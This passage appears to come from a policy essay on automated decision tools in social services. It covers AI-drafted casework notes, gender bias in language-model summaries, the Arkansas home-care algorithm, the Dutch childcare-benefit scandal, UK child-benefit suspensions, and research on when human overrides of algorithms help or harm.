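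In the formula d = g(s, h), a risk score is s, and the caseworker still has to form her own judgement, h. A program's draft helps to form h. She therefore has no output to override in the usual sense, and an agency could report that a person made every decision even though the program had shaped how each caseworker understood the case. Counting her edits would reveal some disagreement, but it would miss any omission she did not notice, and a missing sentence is harder to spot than a false one.

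Workers face the same pressures with a draft as with a score. Accepting the draft saves the time it would take to correct it. The draft may influence later readers even more, such as a manager who approves a care package or a caseworker who inherits the file, because they did not attend the visit and have only the text.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined transcription tools in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), drawing on interviews with social workers in English and Scottish councils. They said the tools saved them time on paperwork and let them pay more attention to the person in front of them. This matters in a job where people often write up visits in the evening. But some had found invented material in the drafts, including suicidal thoughts that the person had never mentioned. If an error like that stayed in the care record, it could change how every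 later professional treats that person.

The reported savings come from people's own estimates, and they depend on how carefully staff check the drafts:

time saved = time to write a note − time to check and correct a draft

If a note takes 60 minutes to write and carefully checking the tool's draft takes 25, the tool saves 35 minutes. If the social worker skims the draft in 5 minutes, it saves 55. A council that judges the tool only by time saved will rate it most successful among the staff who check least. If the council then raises caseloads to use up the 55 minutes, staff will no longer have time to check drafts carefully.

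A draft can also mislead even when every sentence in it is defensible. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a second version of each with the person's gender reversed, and had several language models summarise both versions. Since only the gender differed, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

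The results depended heavily on the model. Meta's Llama 3 produced no gender differences on any measure, while Google's Gemma produced the largest. Gemma's summaries put more emphasis on men's physical and mental health problems, described them more directly, and more often played down women's needs. One pair of summaries described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the woman's summary might well offer less help.

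Rickman did not test whether social workers would have offered less. Some might have gone back to the full record. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better or worse. But a caseworker would find the bias very hard to catch in ordinary work, because she sees one summary of one woman and never the version the model would have written about a man. Checking each draft more carefully would not solve this. A council can find the problem by repeating Rickman's comparison on its supplier's model, and would need to do so again whenever the supplier changes the model.

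## What service users gain and lose

Unlike a caseworker's mistake, which usually affects one person, a mistake in a tool affects everyone whose case has the feature the tool gets wrong. The language model that played down older women's needs is an example. When an agency replaces many caseworkers with one rule, it can therefore change who suffers from errors even if the number of errors stays the same.

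### Who bears the errors

Suppose 10,000 people apply for home care, and 500 of them have a condition that the assessment form omits. Caseworkers who err at random in 5 per cent of cases make 500 errors, about 25 of them among people with the condition. A formula that wrongly assesses everyone with the condition and no one else also makes 500 errors.

| | Caseworkers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 500 people with the condition | 25 | 500 |
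| Errors among the other 9,500 | 475 | 0 |
| Total errors | 500 | 500 |
| Risk of an error for someone with the condition | 5% | 100% |
| Risk for everyone else | 5% | 0% |

An agency that monitors only its error rate would see no difference between the two, even though the risk for someone with the condition has risen twentyfold.

The difference grows when people ask for a second decision. If a different caseworker looks afresh at the 25 wrongly decided cases and is also wrong 5 per cent of the time, about one of those people will get the wrong decision twice. If a reviewer runs the same answers through the same formula, all 500 people it got wrong will get the wrong decision again. The same thing happens at each yearly reassessment, so the formula's errors keep affecting the same people, while the caseworkers' errors affect different people over time. Savings and relatives can often cover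 a short gap in care, but few people can manage for ten years without help they need.

A shared cause also makes errors easier to fix. The agency can add the missing question to the form and correct all 500 cases together, whereas unrelated lapses have to be corrected one by one. But somebody first has to notice the pattern, which is difficult when 500 people each receive a letter and do not know about the others.

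The example favors caseworkers by assuming that they err at random. If many of them share a prejudice, their errors will also fall on one group. A formula may also make fewer errors overall. If it misjudged only half of the people with the condition, it would make 250 errors, half as many as the caseworkers, but those people's risk would still be ten times what it was with caseworkers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more one cares about a heavy loss to a few people than about small risks to many.

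### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides to help disabled and frail older people at home under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For years a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to award. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes and took that decision away from the nurses. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal government had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool.

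Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide from the lawyers who fought the change, explains that nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm now sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with its own number of care hours. Only about 60 of the answers affected the result, and for some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item could mean dozens fewer hours a month. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

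The programme had about 8,800 recipients, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that most could now get fewer than 40 hours of care a week. Nurses had been able to award up to 48 hours to older people and 56 to younger disabled people. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours. In 2016 a nurse entered her answers into the computer and told her she would get 32, although her condition had not improved. A group of recipients alleged in court that the average cut was 43 per cent, the same as hers, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, puts the cuts for people with conditions such as multiple sclerosis at 20 to 50 per cent. It describes people lying in their own waste and getting bed sores because nobody came to turn them.

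These figures come from people who sued and from their lawyers, so they do not describe the whole caseload. State officials said many recipients had gained hours, but recipients complained that the state never produced data on how many gained or lost.

The lawsuits uncovered two faults. In a federal case, the tool's developer, Brant Fries, agreed to recalculate the hours for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, and the state's lawyer then admitted that they were wrong. The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems with diabetes. Fries later told the state that this had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of recipients, although he did not regard it as an error, since New York used the same version. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. This undisputed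 error closely resembles the omitted condition in the example above.

The Markup (2020) reports that recipients had little chance of challenging the algorithm without the litigation. At one point, 196 people had appealed against their cuts and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. An appeal officer who looked at one person's file could see that the answers were accurate and that the computer had produced a number. Finding the coding error required knowing how the algorithm was supposed to treat cerebral palsy.

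Courts repeatedly stopped the state from cutting care, but mainly because of how it had introduced and explained the algorithm. In October 2016 a federal judge barred the state from cutting Jacobs's care until it could explain the cut. She died the next week, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Plaintiffs' welfare at risk, says filing*. The state later improved its notices and resumed the cuts. Seven recipients then sued in state court, which temporarily protected their hours of care in February 2017. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order.

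In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, banned the algorithm for everyone until the state adopted it properly, because the original public notice had not explained the change. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department obtained legislators' approval for an emergency rule the same week. The trial court held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the order. In a dissent quoted by the newspaper, the chief justice wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" Griffen's ruling.

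The state stopped using the algorithm after 2018 and replaced it with a simpler one. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system classed 30 per cent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their help before they could appeal. The advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. They had defeated the first algorithm, but its replacement did not restore the nurses' judgement, and some people lost more under the new system.

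### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards childcare costs in advance and checks the details later. From 2013 it used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the government presented the system as an objective replacement for caseworkers' discretion, but that its design treated dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gave a slightly different account of the use of nationality in 2020, finding that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as a risk indicator and that the tax authority had also unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

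Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the model had selected those applications. An official who knows that a file was flagged because of the applicant's nationality can discount the warning. If she knows only that the score is high, she may take an ordinary gap in the paperwork as evidence of fraud.

A strict repayment rule then made small faults very expensive. The tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs were entitled to no benefit for that year. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 and the benefit covers 80 per cent, or €12,000. She has to pay the other €3,000 but can prove only €2,500 of it. Under a proportional rule, she would keep €11,600, which is 80 per cent of the €14,500 she can account for, and repay €400. Under the strict rule, she has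 to repay the full €12,000, thirty times as much.

The rule also multiplied the effect of any bias in the model. Imagine that officials check 10 per cent of non-Dutch parents and 5 per cent of Dutch parents, and find a fault like this one in a tenth of the files in each group:

expected repayment = chance of a check × chance of a fault × amount owed

Under the proportional rule, the average non-Dutch parent would lose €4 and the average Dutch parent €2. Under the strict rule, they would lose €120 and €60. The model is equally biased in both cases, but the gap between the two groups grows from €2 to €60. The averages also don't show that most parents pay nothing, while a few owe so much that they can lose their homes.

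Some parents suffered without being selected by the model. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. Officials labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an ordinary repayment plan.

O'Sullivan puts the number of wrongly accused families in the tens of thousands. The Council of State, the highest court in these cases, accepted the strict rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. The data protection regulator found the tax authority's use of nationality discriminatory and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. The state promised affected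 parents at least €30,000 each, but has taken years to assess their claims.

### Child benefit in the United Kingdom

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose it, but many do not tell HMRC they have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tested a way to find them in 2024. The Home Office, the interior ministry, checked claimants against airline records and reported those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then looked for signs that these people were still employed in Britain, and removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

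HMRC dropped this employment check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff but had to use temporary workers, and considered the check too complicated for them because it required judgement. Staff suspended each family's payments at the start of the enquiry and then asked the parents to prove they lived in Britain. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and discovered only later.

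The airline data include people who intended to travel but did not. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC suspected one family of emigrating after their child had a seizure at the departure gate and they missed the flight. Sharna Vincent received a letter about a 2023 trip to Portugal two years after her family had cancelled it because of a serious illness, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*.

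HMRC has several times revised its count of families whose child benefit it wrongly suspended. In November 2025 its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that more than 3,600 of the 23,794 families had proved eligible (BBC, *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*). By January the number was about 17,000 (PublicTechnology, *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle*, 2026). HMRC corrected the figures in March after rechecking its data (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise*, 2026). Marks (2026) gave the latest count in a September letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and found about 9,300 ineligible, with around 100 cases still open.

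Both numbers are somewhat uncertain. HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not reply, so the 9,300 may include eligible families who never managed to answer. The number of ineligible families has fallen by about 300 since February as people asked for reviews. HMRC may also have counted some ineligible families as eligible, because it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents once the problems became clear. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof.

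The errors were especially common in Northern Ireland. Many people there fly out from Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the border, so the data include their departure but not their return. Of the 826 families in Northern Ireland whose payments HMRC suspended, 744 (90 per cent) were eligible, compared with about 60 per cent in the rest of the UK.

HMRC apologised, repaid the missing money and brought back the employment check. From March 2026 it gave families at least a month to reply before suspending anything, and it removed people who had travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland. It also added ferry and rail records. However, the employment check will miss some self-employed people because the payroll system does not cover them. They may now make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if the total falls.

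HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had made each suspension by hand. But those staff had not checked for the evidence that most easily cleared people, and that check would have protected families much more than a person's involvement did here.

### Money, delay, paperwork and a hearing

An agency can pay back money more easily than it can make up for lost care. HMRC could repay a family all the child benefit they had missed. Arkansas could restore Tammy Dobbs's 56 hours of care a week, but nobody could give her the help she had needed while her hours were cut.

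Delay harms people even if they eventually get everything back. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension withholds about £360. Unlike a well-off family, a poor one may have to borrow or miss a rent payment while it waits. HMRC had settled 76 per cent of the eligible families' cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December, but it could not tell the auditors how long the average family had waited.

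People also lose time proving that the agency is wrong. HMRC sent a 14-page form with 73 questions to parents who had apparently travelled to most European countries. Families had to find documents such as bank statements, school letters and medical records. Before the expansion, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families, which it preferred to asking every claimant to confirm their eligibility regularly.

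HMRC's reasoning has some basis. If all 6.9 million families spent ten minutes on a form, it would take them 1.15 million hours in total. If 14,400 wrongly suspected families each spent ten hours finding documents, it would take them 144,000 hours. Targeting would save everyone else a great deal of time, but each wrongly suspected family would spend sixty times as long as under the general check, with its payments stopped. HMRC could have kept most of the saving and avoided most of the distress by shortening the form and continuing to pay until people had replied, as it later did.

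By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. It cites the low compensation and the small number of complaints as signs that the effect on claimants was limited. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and people who have just spent weeks proving where they live may not want to start another claim. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the exercise, which suggests that many more families had trouble than made formal complaints.

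Some people object most to having nobody who can listen to them. Dobbs pleaded with the nurse who gave her the new result, but the nurse could neither change nor explain it. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer, said nurses told his clients, "It's not me; it's the computer." A hearing matters partly because it uncovers facts the form leaves out, and partly because it shows people that somebody has considered their situation, which they may value even if they lose. An agency can easily provide the appearance of a hearing, but people gain little from a sympathetic conversation with someone who has no power to help them.

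### Separating the tool from the policy and the budget

One can estimate how much harm a tool causes by imagining competent caseworkers applying the same policy with the same budget but without the tool. Any harm that would still occur comes from the policy or the shortage of money.

In Arkansas, the algorithm assigned each person to a group, but the state chose how many hours of care each group received. In an invented example, a woman with cerebral palsy drops from 56 hours to 32, when correct coding would have given her 37. The coding error accounts for five of the lost hours, and the state's new limits account for the other 19. The real split is unknown, but many people would clearly still have had their care cut if the algorithm had been coded perfectly. De Liban himself considered the general lack of help a larger problem than the algorithm.

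The Dutch repayment rule would have ruined some parents even if officials had picked files at random. The model made foreign and poor families more likely to face it. Correcting the model would have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it much. O'Sullivan similarly argues that an algorithm can be statistically fair and still be predatory if the policy it serves is punitive.

In Britain, HMRC suspected the wrong people because of the travel data and the missing check, not because child benefit depends on living in the country. Suspending payments before people could reply made each mistake more harmful. HMRC reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases it had closed since restarting in March 2026 were ineligible. The rest were still eligible, but most of them probably kept their payments while they replied. These early results may not be typical, since HMRC had opened almost 4,100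 enquiries by then, but they show that an agency can greatly reduce the harm from its errors even if it still makes them.

The test has a limit, because caseworkers do not always apply a policy as written. A nurse who had seen Dobbs at home might have found a reason to award her more hours than a harsh new guideline suggested. Once a table fixes the hours, legislators can cut everyone's care by changing a few numbers, and no caseworker can soften the effect. This discretion has drawbacks, since it depends on having a sympathetic nurse and uses money that voters may have meant for someone else. But when a tool removes it, service users bear the full effect of a policy that caseworkers had quietly moderated, and it is reasonable to count some of that loss against the tool.

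### What people gain

Most applicants have ordinary cases, and a good rule can help them considerably, for example by getting them paid sooner. Trelleborg, the Swedish town whose robot handles social assistance, promises decisions within days. HMRC's correction of its errors is another example. When its staff finally checked the families whose payments had been suspended against employment records, 5,327 families got their money back automatically by mid-November 2025, without filling in the long form. Agencies could use their data this way more often, so that people don't have to prove what the state already knows.

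There is good evidence that decisions often depend on who handles the case, and a common rule can also prevent this. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) compared examiners who decide applications for American disability insurance. They estimated that for 23 per cent of applicants, the award could depend on which examiner handled the application. Swedish employment advisers who used the same tool also differed widely in how often they left jobseekers to search alone. If one of two equally disabled people is refused a pension because of the order in which their files arrived, that person has a legitimate complaint.

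Uniformity is valuable only if the rule is reasonably accurate, since a uniform rule can treat everyone with cerebral palsy equally badly. Uniformity also requires assessors to record similar answers for similar people. De Liban says assessments in Arkansas produced wildly different scores for people whose condition had not changed. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens.

Some service users may prefer a program because an official has treated them badly. Filling in a form spares them from dealing with an official who might judge their accent or remember an argument from last year, and people who find it humiliating to ask for money may find it easier online. This benefit is harder to measure than waiting times, partly because people who avoid an office leave no record of why.

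Arkansas could have kept more of the benefits of consistency while avoiding some of the damage. Fries says he advises agencies to let existing recipients keep their old hours or change them gradually, and to give staff some discretion to adjust the result. He says the state did not follow this advice. If it had, people who had organised their lives around 56 hours of help would have had time to make other arrangements, and nurses could have corrected the most obvious mistakes while the state looked for their cause.

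### How people judge human and automated decisions

How people judge automated decisions depends on the task. Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to judge workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but considered the algorithm less fair and trustworthy for hiring and evaluating performance. By analogy, applicants might accept a program that adds up their income but object to one that decides whether they are trying hard enough to find work.

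*In AI We Trust?* (Araujo, Helberger and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 958 Dutch adults about decisions in the media, health and justice. Respondents worried about automation in general, but they often rated specific automated decisions as highly as those by human experts, or higher. Polls about automation in general may therefore exaggerate opposition to particular systems.

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that people thought an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. This affected their opinion more than being told that the algorithm was biased against certain groups. Agencies should therefore be careful with satisfaction surveys, which may mostly reflect how many people got what they asked for.

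An explanation can help people accept a decision. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports two survey experiments in the Netherlands, one about a refused visa and one about a suspected case of welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for a decision did more for people's trust than opening the algorithm to outside inspection. But trust is a poor goal on its own, since a clear explanation of a wrong decision could persuade someone not to challenge it.

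Most participants in these experiments were members of the public judging imaginary cases, with no benefit at stake. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) came closer to service users' own views. It reports workshops on child welfare algorithms with 83 people, including families who had been involved with the system and staff who worked in it. Participants' distrust of the existing system was an important reason for their discomfort with algorithms. A family who believes that caseworkers already treat them unfairly has little reason to welcome a score that helps the same agency decide whom to investigate. The workshops cannot show how common this view is, but experiments with people who had no experience of the system would not have revealed it.

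Average opinion is also a poor measure of errors that fall on a small group. If an agency surveyed the 10,000 applicants in the example after the formula had decided their cases, most of the 95 per cent who received the correct result would probably call the system fair. The 500 people whose condition the form omits would barely affect the average. To learn how the formula affects them, the agency would have to survey them separately, which it can do only if it knows they exist.

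## When professionals can contest a machine output

A nurse visiting someone at home may see straight away that the formula has misjudged him because the assessment form omits his condition. Whether her disagreement changes the result depends on what the agency lets her do. She may be able to replace the output herself, correct the information it was based on, refer the case to someone more senior, or press for a change to the tool.

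| Route | Who decides | Rough speed | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The caseworker, sometimes with a supervisor's or committee's approval | Minutes to days | One case |
| Correction of inputs | The caseworker or, after the decision, an official who can reopen the assessment | Minutes before the decision, weeks after it | One case, and later ones that use the same record |
| Escalation | A senior official or central team | Days to weeks | One case, unless the team also looks for patterns |
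| Challenge to the tool | The agency's leaders, legislators or a court, often after auditors, a union or a professional body objects | Months to years | The rule, though not always past decisions |

### Four routes to a different result

An override is usually the fastest way to contest an output, and the caseworker who makes it has often met the service user. But an override doesn't change the formula, so the person with the omitted condition will need another one at his next reassessment, when a different caseworker may not notice the problem.

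Correcting an input can have a longer-lasting effect. If a file wrongly shows that a widower lives with his wife, fixing the record also prevents that error in every later calculation that uses it. Swedish employment advisers can make such corrections while the jobseeker is in the room, whereas Australian home care delegates have 42 days after a decision to request one. Correcting inputs doesn't help someone whose record is accurate but whose result is still wrong.

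Escalation helps only if the person at the top has a power that the caseworker lacks, so Australia's planned escalation route for home care may achieve little without a change in the law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a formal procedure for disagreements in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The procedure would cover disputes between two human overseers, or between an overseer and a high-confidence system output, with a documented way to break ties. Without it, the dispute may go to a manager who mainly wants to clear the queue.

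Challenging the tool itself takes longest. Poland's profiling program began in 2014, and the Constitutional Court did not rule against it until 2018. Unions and professional bodies can collect complaints from members who each see only a few cases, and can object publicly on behalf of employees who might fear for their jobs. But they need the agency to tell them how the tool works. According to AlgorithmWatch, Simon Vinge, an economist at a Swedish union that represents social workers, reported the municipality of Trelleborg to the Parliamentary Ombudsman after failing to get an adequate explanation of its social assistance robot.

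The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a professional body that had similar trouble over England's school exams in 2020. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help examine the algorithm, but Ofqual wanted non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the society. Ofqual's advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Officials dropped the grades only after students protested.

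For a faster response to a suspected fault in the tool, the EDPS checklist includes letting front-line staff pause the whole system without risk of reprisal. Agencies would have to decide in advance what happens to service users during the pause. Continuing existing payments is fairly easy, but new applicants for home care would have to wait longer unless staff could assess them without the tool.

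### What an override needs to work

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for overseeing a system effectively. The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning a good enough understanding of the situation. She also needs self-control and the right intentions, since someone who is too exhausted to concentrate or does not care about the outcome will not prevent much harm.

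Causal power, the ability to change the outcome, depends first on legal authority. The EDPS says it is a common mistake to assume that staff can always override a system because a person is involved, and recommends that agencies state this power explicitly in the job description. If the law ties the decision to the formula, an agency cannot give staff this authority by adding an override button.

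Besides understanding the tool, a caseworker needs relevant information that the tool lacks. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a judge and an algorithm that both have a defendant's criminal record. The judge also hears how the defendant answers questions in court, while the algorithm can draw on a large database of past defendants. If the judge ignored his answers and only weighed the record differently, she would be doing the task the algorithm does best, and the long line of research comparing experts with formulas suggests that she would usually do no better.

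A caseworker's reason for overriding a score should name a fact that someone else can check and explain why it matters, such as "Her daughter moved away in May, so nobody helps her to bed" rather than "the score seems low for her." A good reason may also reveal what the form is missing. However, experienced caseworkers sometimes sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. An agency could let them make a temporary override and visit again before requiring a full justification.

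Professionals need time to find the facts that would justify contesting an output. The EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload per shift and says that staff should not have other tasks while they review outputs. An agency that adopts a tool mainly to cut staff costs will find this hard to accept, because careful checking uses up some of the saving.

Caseworkers also need protection from punishment when a reasonable override turns out badly. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied American bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She thinks the recommendations may have reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a caseworker who departs from a tool gives up some protection, and her employer has to replace that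 protection if it wants her honest opinion.

Finally, caseworkers and their agency need to learn whether the overrides were right.

### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose that a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Caseworkers override 80 of its outputs. Each override of a wrong output removes an error, and each override of a right one adds an error:

errors afterwards = 100 − wrong outputs overridden + right outputs overridden

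If 60 of the 80 overridden outputs were wrong, the total number of errors falls to 100 − 60 + 20 = 60. If only 30 were wrong, it rises to 100 − 30 + 50 = 120. When all errors are equally serious, overrides therefore help if more than half of them replace a wrong output. This rule applies only to yes-or-no decisions. If a tool chooses among eight funding classes, a caseworker can be right that class 3 is wrong and still pick the wrong replacement.

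Errors are seldom equally costly. Imagine that an agency considers it nine times as bad to leave a child in danger as to investigate a family needlessly. The share of overrides that must be right is then

q = L / (L + G)

G is the loss an override prevents if the output was wrong, and L is the loss it causes if the output was right. When a caseworker investigates a family the tool would have dismissed, G is 9 and L is 1, so only one in ten of these overrides has to be right for them to prevent as much loss as they cause. When she dismisses a family the tool would have investigated, G is 1 and L is 9, so nine in ten have to be right.

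Counting a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless investigation can change whether the 80 overrides did more good than harm. Only 30 of them were right, so they increased the number of errors. But if all 80 led to investigations, they would have prevented a loss of 270 (30 × 9) and caused a loss of only 50. If all 80 stopped investigations, they would have prevented a loss of 30 and caused one of 450 (50 × 9). An agency therefore has to count overrides in each direction separately. It also has to defend its ratio, since parents who have been through a needless investigation may think nine to one is far too high.

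The override rate is 8 per cent in all these examples, so an agency has to follow up the cases to learn whether its staff are helping. It should review every override if it can, because a random sample of all decisions would contain few of them. It also needs to check some of the outputs that staff accepted, and the EDPS checklist gives a 10 per cent sample as an example. In a sample of 92 of the 920 accepted outputs, reviewers would expect to find about four errors if caseworkers had caught 60 of the tool's mistakes, and seven if they had caught 30. That difference is too small to distinguish the two cases reliably, but a review of all 80 overrides would easily show whether 60 or 30 of them were right.

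Even a careful follow-up misses some outcomes, because an override changes what the agency can observe. If a judge detains a man whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how he would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem with bail decisions from a large American city. Defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The researchers could use the lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released more people. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse just for being more lenient.

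On average, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a rise of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence.

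These were judges, not social-service staff, and the law told them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A caseworker who predicts one outcome less accurately than a tool may be serving other legitimate aims. But the result is a strong reason not to assume that professional overrides are usually improvements. Most Swedish employment advisers also did no better than their tool at choosing people for programmes, although the Colorado child protection teams had better results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, accordingly defines human oversight as reducing both the risks from AI and the risks that human intervention introduces.

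Most caseworkers override a tool too rarely for an agency to identify the most accurate ones and let only them override it. If a caseworker makes eight overrides in a year and five are right, she may just be lucky, since someone with a 50 per cent chance of being right each time would get at least five right 36 per cent of the time. Agencies could instead group overrides by reason. If those based on a recent change in the family usually turn out well and those based on a parent's attitude usually turn out badly, all the staff can learn from this, and the designers can add a question about recent changes to the form.

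### The case for restricting overrides

Agencies can have good reasons to restrict overrides even if most overrides are right. If one assessor readily raises budgets and another never does, a justified increase for one person can be unfair to another whose assessor wanted to avoid the paperwork.

Overrides also allow favouritism. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a sentencing study in which Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. A judge might have a defensible reason to be lenient with a very young defendant, but not to treat defendants differently by race.

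The strongest reason to restrict overrides in social care is the budget, because an override can use up a place or money that someone else would have received. An agency could limit this by giving each team a fixed number of overrides, but a cap changes how staff use them.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this choice using homelessness services. By default, a scarce place in transitional housing goes to the most vulnerable household. A caseworker can use an override to give the place to another household that would benefit more. Since her overrides are limited, she should use one only if

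gain from overriding now > expected value of saving the override

Suppose a professional has one override left and two decisions to make. She has an even chance of agreeing with the default in the second decision. If she disagrees, overriding it will gain 10 points of welfare on average. Saving the override is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If overriding the first default would gain only 4 points, she should accept it, even though she believes it is the worse choice.

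A caseworker with a capped number of overrides should use them early if they usually bring similar gains. If a few bring enormous gains, as when a place gets a family out of immediate danger, she should wait for such a case. Pokharel and colleagues also prove that multiplying all the gains by the same amount would not change how often an ideal caseworker overrides, because the value of waiting would rise as much as the value of overriding now. A low override rate under a cap therefore does not show that the gains are small.

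Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from St. Louis. Caseworkers there departed from the default more often when people had just left a scarce form of housing, freeing places. Departures were also most common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, so a family's chances may have depended partly on when it asked for help. But the researchers had to reconstruct the default from past decisions, so these departures are not recorded overrides of a real tool. They also point out that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing.

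Even so, the model shows that a cap on overrides may lead staff to knowingly let smaller mistakes stand. An agency could reduce this problem by exempting corrections of plain errors, such as a misrecorded diagnosis, and capping only overrides that rest on a different judgement of need. Written reasons would let the agency tell the two apart.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks human oversight is the wrong basis for regulating government algorithms. He surveyed 41 policies that require it for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies ask of them, so the policies give the public a false sense of security and make flawed tools seem acceptable. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm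 at all and to give evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would then review this case through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

Recent research supports the claim that people are poor at correcting an algorithm's bias. In an experiment that EU Policy Lab (2025) describes, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. In results for 1,411 participants, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

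None of these people worked in social services, but caseworkers would face the same difficulty, because bias is a pattern across many decisions and an overseer usually sees one at a time. If a tool wrongly rejects 12 per cent of women and 8 per cent of men, nobody can tell that from one woman's file. Agencies need to test for bias in the data rather than rely on caseworkers to notice it.

Human oversight may also fail to improve on the tool. *Man and machine* describes an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people made more accurate predictions with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still did considerably worse than the algorithm alone.

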